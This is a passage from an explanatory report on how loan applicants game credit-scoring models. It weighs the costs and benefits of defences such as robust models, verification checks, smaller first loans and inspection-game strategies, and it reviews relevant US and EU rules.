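Applicants often don't behave as these models predict. In Kenya, people who didn't know the formula changed their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than not. Milli and colleagues add that people may take time to learn how to game a new rule, and suggest that a lender could raise its cutoff gradually.

The invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose only a share r of applicants respond to the cutoff, and the others are otherwise the same. If the lender leaves the cutoff at 58, some of those who respond get in when they shouldn't. If it raises the cutoff, it loses creditworthy people who don't respond. The lender's loss is smallest when it raises the cutoff by

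r × G/c

When half the applicants respond, the best cutoff is 65.5, and the lender loses about $10,000. It loses about $20,000 whether it keeps the cutoff at 58 or raises it all the way to 73. If fewer than half respond, raising the cutoff to 73 is worse than keeping it at 58.

Experiments by Hardt and colleagues on spam in a Brazilian social network also support a compromise. Their robust classifier beat an ordinary one even with only a little gaming and inaccurate cost estimates, but mixtures of the two often gave the best balance. Spammers probably watch a filter more closely than most borrowers watch a credit score.

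A lender could try to learn people's costs from how they respond. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the decision-maker knows neither people's true features nor their costs, and adjusts its rule after each round of responses. This approach suits a spam filter better than a lender, which may have to wait years to see who repays.

The calculation can also be wrong if applicants value approval differently. Creditworthy people often have other offers, so they may value approval at only $500 and be willing to buy just five points. With a cutoff of 73, the lender would then lose everyone with an honest score between 58 and 68, along with $18,000 in expected profit. Riskier applicants with nowhere else to borrow would be more willing to raise their scores.

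Some of the rise in scores may also reflect real improvements in how borrowers handle credit. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received messages saying they could see their FICO score. The messages reduced late payments and raised scores.

If a share q of each added point reflects a real fall in risk, the lender needs to raise its cutoff by only (1 − q) × G/c to avoid losing money on applicants who raise their scores. In the example, the cutoff rises by 10 points instead of 15 if a third of each added point reflects lower risk, and doesn't rise if all of it does.

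Researchers have recently tried to do without a known cost for each change. Kühne and colleagues proved guarantees for features that resist gaming without assuming such a cost, but the lender has to know which features applicants can change and how those features relate to repayment. Even a real change may not last. Kühne and colleagues cite evidence from car insurance that drivers behave differently while an insurer is temporarily monitoring them, which makes the insurer's predictions worse. Similarly, a borrower might pay off a credit card before applying and run the balance up again a month later. The lender should count only the part of the change that lasts for the life of the loan.

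## Working out whether a defence pays for itself

A defence costs the lender something on every application but saves money only on the evaders it stops. For example, the earlier $10,000 loan earns $1,200 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if they default. Approving an evader with a true PD of 30% therefore loses the lender an average of $960 compared with refusing the loan.

### How many attempts make a defence worthwhile

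Suppose the lender can replace its undefended model with a robust one that makes slightly worse decisions about honest applicants. Let A be the profit it gives up per applicant, m the share of applicants who attempt evasion, and s₀ and s₁ the shares of attempts that succeed against the old and new models. The robust model pays if

A < m × (s₀ − s₁) × $960

Suppose a defence costs the lender $12 in ordinary profit per applicant and cuts the success rate of evasion from 80% to 30%, saving $480 per attempt. It breaks even when 12 / 480, or 2.5%, of applicants attempt evasion. With 10,000 applicants, that is 250 attempts. The defence reduces the number that succeed from 200 to 75, which saves the lender $120,000, the same amount it loses in ordinary profit.

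An attempt counts as successful here only if the lender would otherwise have refused the applicant. Lies by applicants who would have got the loan anyway don't count, although those applicants may pay too little interest.

Verification leaves the model alone and catches evaders afterwards. If 2.5% of applicants attempt evasion, 80% of them fool the model and a check catches 90% of those, checking is worth up to

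0.025 × 0.80 × 0.90 × $960 = $17.28 per application

The lender can skip checks on applications that the model refuses. If it approves 60% of applicants, each check is then worth up to $28.80. The cost of a check should include the profit lost from honest customers it drives away. An honest borrower with a 12% probability of default brings an expected profit of $336, so if 1% of these borrowers give up because of the delay, a $10 check costs $13.36.

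### What a point of accuracy is worth

Most studies of robust models report a fall in AUC, which the lender has to convert into dollars to find A. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026), a study of how loan servicers choose which struggling borrowers to help, gives a formula for the value of a ranking:

value per applicant = R × p × (1 − p) × (AUC − ½)

Here p is the share of applicants who would succeed and R is the payoff from a success. The formula compares the ranking with a random choice and averages over every share of applicants the servicer could afford to help, from none to all.

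When a lender replaces a defaulter with a repayer, a $6,000 loss becomes a $1,200 profit, so R is $7,200. If 20% of applicants would default, one point of AUC (0.01) is worth $11.52 per applicant. The $12 in the example therefore corresponds to a drop of about one point. A drop of that size is realistic. On Prosper loans, training against the fast gradient method lowered the AUC of Niewzwaag and colleagues' logistic regression by 0.7 points on unaltered applications and that of their transformer by 1.2 points. Those drops would cost this lender about $8 and $14 per applicant.

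The conversion is rough. The formula assumes that lending to any of the borrowers would be profitable and that only a shortage of funds limits lending, but this lender loses money on anyone with a PD above 16.7%. The formula also averages over approval rates near 0% and 100%, where the ranking hardly matters. If the gap between two models rises and falls in a smooth arch between those extremes, a lender that approves half its applicants loses about $17 per point, not $11.52.

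AUC can even favour the wrong model. In an example from *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026), two models rank the same ten applicants, five of whom will repay. From safest to riskiest, with 1 for a repayer and 0 for a defaulter, the rankings are:

- Model A: 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, an AUC of 0.80
- Model B: 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0, an AUC of 0.72

A lender with money for three loans approves two applicants who repay and one who defaults under model A, but three who repay under model B. With the $10,000 loan, the lender loses $3,600 using model A and earns $3,600 using model B. Model A has the higher AUC because it better ranks applicants further down the list, whom this lender will refuse anyway. *The shape of an ROC curve in the evaluation of credit scoring models* (2024) finds that models with the same AUC can differ in economic benefit.

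The estimated cost of a defence depends heavily on how its loss of accuracy is converted into money. The defence that Djilani and colleagues tested on TabPFNv2 lowered AUC by 0.002, which the formula converts to $2.30 per applicant. But their figures also imply about eight more refusals of good borrowers per 1,000 applicants, which would cost $9.60 per applicant unless the defended model also refuses more defaulters. The defence cut successful attacks by about 32 percentage points. At $960 per evader, it therefore breaks even when evaders make up 0.7% of applicants by the AUC method, or 3.1% by the count of refusals. A lender should use AUC only if it can't count decisions at its own cutoff.

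Published estimates of profit vary too. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) reports that a 5% rise in the Gini statistic added about $500,000 a month to profit and 3.5% to the acceptance rate. Gini is 2 × AUC − 1, so if the rise means five Gini points, it equals 2.5 points of AUC. Each AUC point would then be worth $10 per applicant to a lender with 20,000 applications a month and $4 to one with 50,000.

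Papadopoulos calculates in a University of Pavia thesis that five points of AUC could add €0.8 million to €1 million a year on a €3.5 billion retail portfolio. That is about €0.50 a year per point for each €10,000 lent, or about €1.50 over three years, far below $11.52. A lower default rate could explain most of the gap, because the formula gives $1.41 per point when 2% of applicants would default.

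The value of accuracy also depends on the lender's plans. *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be* (2026) notes that a Gini of 0.55 may be ample for a cautious lender but too low for one that wants to grow quickly among riskier customers. A lender that loses accuracy to a defence could try paying to recover it. Kochanski describes an analyst who offers a bank five more Gini points in return for new databases, software and staff time. For the lender in the example, those points would be worth about $29 per applicant, if applicants can't easily manipulate the new data too.

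### Comparing the defences

If 2.5% of applicants attempt evasion and 80% of those attempts succeed, evasion costs the lender $19.20 per applicant, which is the most any defence can save. The table is calculated for a lender that approves 60% of applicants and pays $10 per check, assuming that the number of attempts stays the same.

| Defence | Effect on evaders | Saving per applicant | Cost per applicant | Net |
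|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | Success falls from 80% to 30% | $12.00 | $12.00 | $0 |
| Drop one feature, losing two AUC points | Success falls from 80% to 10% | $16.80 | $23.04 | −$6.24 |
| Raise the cutoff by 0.4 points | Shuts out a few near the cutoff | $0.05 | $0.02 | +$0.03 |
| Lend $2,000 first | Loss per evader falls to $192 | $15.36 | $8.06 | +$7.30 |
| Check every approved application | Catches 90% | $17.28 | $6.00 | +$11.28 |
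| Check a random fifth of approved applications | Catches 18% | $3.46 | $1.20 | +$2.26 |

Dropping a feature saves money only if at least 3.4% of applicants attempt evasion, because it makes the model less accurate for everyone else. Dropping every feature that applicants can change would be much worse. Doing so removed 69% of the Home Credit model's improvement over guessing. A similar loss of ranking power for this lender, from an AUC of 0.70 to 0.56, would cost about $159 per applicant.

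Raising the cutoff saves almost nothing when few people manipulate their scores. The figures in the table come from the earlier example with ten applicants at each score, where the best increase was 15 points multiplied by the share of applicants who respond. If only 2.5% respond, the best increase is less than half a point. The saving grows with the square of the share, reaching about $10 per applicant when half respond. Even if evaders cost $960 each, rather than the example's average of $270, the saving at 2.5% would be only about nine cents per applicant.

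Smaller first loans are usually less worthwhile than they appear in the table, which assumes that the lender recovers 95% of the postponed profit on later loans. A $2,000 loan cuts both the harm from an evader and the profit from an honest borrower by four fifths. If the honest borrowers have an average PD of 12%, the lender postpones $161 of profit per applicant to save $15.36, so it comes out ahead only if it later recovers more than 90% of that profit.

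The table also leaves out any second loan to an evader. An evader with a PD of 30% will probably repay the first loan and qualify for the full $10,000. If the PD on the second loan is also 30%, the lender's expected loss over both is $192 + 0.70 × $960 = $864, only $96 less than if it had lent $10,000 at the start. Starting with the small loan saves $4,800 on a borrower who never repays anything, but a fraudster could still repay the $2,000 to get the $10,000 loan and then default on it.

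Random checks have the same return per check as checking everyone, so in this table a lender that gains from checking a fifth of approved applications would gain five times as much from checking them all. Partial checking makes more sense if it also discourages applicants from trying to manipulate their scores.

### The inputs that decide the answer

The next table varies one input at a time in the verification example and leaves the others at their starting values.

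| Input | Starting value | Range | Most a check is worth per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who attempt evasion | 2.5% | 0.5% to 10% | $3.46 to $69.12 |
| Attempts that fool the model | 80% | 40% to 100% | $8.64 to $21.60 |
| Evaders whom the check catches | 90% | 50% to 100% | $9.60 to $19.20 |
| True PD of evaders | 30% | 20% to 100% | $4.32 to $108.00 |

The share of applicants who attempt evasion and their true probability of default matter most and are the hardest to know. A lender can alter real applications and rescore them to estimate how many attempts would get past its model, and it can test its checks on known forgeries. Neither test shows how many applicants lie or how many of those who do will default.

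The robust model's break-even share depends just as much on the evaders' true PD. If that PD is 20%, each evader costs the lender only $240, and the share has to reach 10% before the model pays for itself. If every evader defaults, a share of 0.4% is enough. At the break-even PD of 16.7%, evaders cost the lender nothing, so no defence against them is worth buying.

Evidence from other loans does little to narrow the range for m. The earlier estimates of misreporting in mortgages ran from just over 9% to about 48%, but they describe completed loans from a period of unusually lax lending, and in many of those loans someone other than the applicant altered the information.

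### Why a successful defence looks unnecessary

The calculations so far hold m fixed, but applicants respond to their chances. If the share who attempt evasion falls from m₀ to m₁ when the lender adopts a robust model, the saving per applicant is

(m₀ × s₀ − m₁ × s₁) × $960

Suppose 6% of applicants attempted evasion under the old model and 80% of them succeeded, while only 1% attempt it under the robust model and 30% of them succeed. The robust model then saves $43.20 per applicant. A manager who puts the current 1% into the break-even inequality gets a saving of only $4.80, less than the $12 the model costs, and may scrap it, which would bring the attempts back.

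Verification has the same problem, and game theorists study it with an inspection game. Take the applicant who values approval at $1,500 and means to repay. Manipulation costs this applicant $200 and fools the model 80% of the time. The lender checks a share a of the applications that the model approves and catches 90% of the evaders it checks. Anyone it catches gets no loan and loses another $500 through worse access to credit. Kireev and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate the chance of detection from public statistics. With that estimate, the applicant's expected profit is

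0.80 × ($1,500 − 0.90 × a × $2,000) − $200 = $1,000 − $1,440 × a

Manipulation pays for an applicant if the lender checks fewer than 69.4% of approved applications. Checking every approved application at $10 each costs the lender $6 per applicant and saves m × 0.80 × 0.90 × $960. Checking therefore pays for itself if m is above 0.87%.

Neither side can settle on a simple plan. If the lender never checks, each attempt earns $1,000 on average, so people attempt evasion. If it always checks, each attempt loses $440 and they stop, but then the checks find nothing and the lender has no reason to continue. The only stable outcome is that 0.87% of applicants attempt evasion and the lender checks 69.4% of the applications it would approve. (If fewer than 0.87% would ever consider manipulation, the lender never checks.)

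Changing the numbers has some unexpected effects:

- Raising the penalty from $500 to $3,000 lets the lender check only 31% of approved applications, but 0.87% of applicants still attempt evasion.
- If forgery becomes free, the lender has to check 83%, and again the share of applicants who attempt evasion doesn't change.
- If the price of a check halves, the share halves too, because checking now pays when fewer people lie.

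The stable outcome costs the lender $6.67 per applicant. The lender can do better by announcing that it will check 70% of approved applications and doing so even when the checks find nothing. No applicant with these payoffs would then attempt evasion, and the checks would cost $4.20 per applicant. To make the promise believable, the lender could publish how many checks it made each year.

This doesn't work on a borrower who plans to keep the whole $10,000. That borrower's expected profit is $7,800 − $7,560 × a, which is still $240 when the lender checks everyone, so better detection would help more than extra checks. Real applicants also won't know their chances this precisely, so the lender should expect some to underestimate the risk of a check and try anyway, even at 70%.

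### Measuring how many applicants manipulate

The random audit against outside records described earlier is the most direct way to estimate m, provided it includes applications the model rejected. Without them, the audit would miss failed attempts, which the lender needs to know about to predict how a different model would perform.

If m is 2.5%, an audit of 1,000 applications should find about 25 manipulated ones, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The estimate could be anything from 1.5% to 3.5%, which isn't precise enough to decide on a model that breaks even at 2.5%. With 4,000 applications, the margin shrinks to half a point. A much lower share is easier to establish, because a lender that finds no manipulation in 1,000 applications can be fairly confident that m is below 0.3%.

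Errors in the audit can matter more than the size of the sample. Someone may have changed jobs since applying, or given income before tax where the records show it after tax. If the audit catches a share q of real manipulation and wrongly flags a share f of honest applications,

m = (share flagged − f) / (q − f)

If the audit flags 2.5% of applications, catches 90% of manipulation and never flags an honest applicant, the true share of manipulated applications is 2.8%. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest applications, the true share is 1.7%. A second, more careful review of the flagged applications would cost little because there are few of them.

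Measuring the harm takes longer and costs more. To learn how many evaders default, the lender has to pay out their loans and wait. An audit of 4,000 applications would find about 100 manipulators, 80 of whom would get loans. If 30% of the 80 default, the margin of error is ten percentage points, so their true PD could be between 20% and 40%, and the cost of an evader between $240 and $1,680. The audits would cost $40,000 at $10 each, and the lender would lose about $77,000 on the 80 loans. That may be worthwhile for a lender with hundreds of thousands of applicants, but evasion costs a lender with 10,000 applicants only $192,000 in total.

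To measure deterrence, a lender has to compare applicants who expect the defence with applicants who don't. Secretly exempting a random 5% of applicants from checks shows what the checks catch but not how many people they discourage, because the exempt applicants still expect to be checked. The lender could get a better estimate of deterrence by announcing the checks in some regions before others and auditing applications in both groups. Applicants in different regions may differ in other ways, so the lender should also audit both groups before the announcement.

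### American rules on refusals and models

US lenders can't protect a feature from manipulation by hiding that they use it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of Regulation B's notice rules, a lender that refuses an application because of a credit score must give reasons that relate to the factors it actually scored. It may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repayment.

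A refusal notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The rules set no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help. Refused applicants therefore learn which features to change, but not by how much. The Kenyan participants learned more because they saw the whole formula, so the 23% rise in error in that experiment is not a good estimate of how much these notices increase error.

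If an application passes the score but fails a later review by a person, the reasons the lender gives for refusing it must come from that review. A lender that refuses someone after a person reviews their income documents must therefore say so. The notice may help deter others by showing that the lender checks.

The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on these notices. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, withdrawn on May 12, 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular on refusal notices and sample forms. The circulars interpreted Regulation B, so withdrawing them did not remove the duty to give specific reasons.

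On July 21, 2026, Regulation B, the US rule against credit discrimination, stopped making lenders liable for disparate impact, which means harming a protected group disproportionately without intending to. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair-housing groups and two companies have challenged the change in court, with written arguments due to continue until January 12, 2027. A higher cutoff that burdens Black applicants more than white ones therefore carries less legal risk under this regulation than it did a year ago, but the court could restore the old rule. A lender choosing a defence that will take years to pay off should allow for that possibility.

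The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7 on April 17. It covers statistical models and machine learning but not generative or agentic AI, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It describes good practice, such as comparing predictions with outcomes and validating scores bought from vendors, but sets no enforceable standards, so it doesn't oblige banks to test for manipulation. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI.

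Validating any new model adds a fixed cost, which is highest per applicant for small lenders. If testing and documenting a robust model costs $200,000, a lender with 10,000 applicants pays $20 per applicant, and its break-even share rises from 2.5% to 6.7%. For a lender with 500,000 applicants, the share rises only to 2.6%.

### The EU AI Act

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A separate tool for spotting forged pay stubs may therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to a robust scoring model, though probably not if it also estimates creditworthiness.

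The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the Act's robustness requirements for high-risk systems, which must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err. It is unclear whether these requirements cover an applicant who lies on a form that the lender asked them to fill in. The applicant is not obviously unauthorised, and a false income exploits the lender's trust as much as a flaw in the model. The article also requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies that arise from contact with people, and this requirement may fit ordinary false answers better.

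Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, but sets no minimum AUC under attack and no maximum success rate for evaders. It also requires the system's instructions to state its accuracy. Systems that keep learning in use need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could affect lenders that retrain continuously on the behaviour their own scores produced.

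None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The EU adopted the final text on June 29, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A private lender's system in use before the new start date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that waits until 2028 to add adversarial training or drop several features might therefore bring an exempt model under the Act, and should include the cost of compliance in A.
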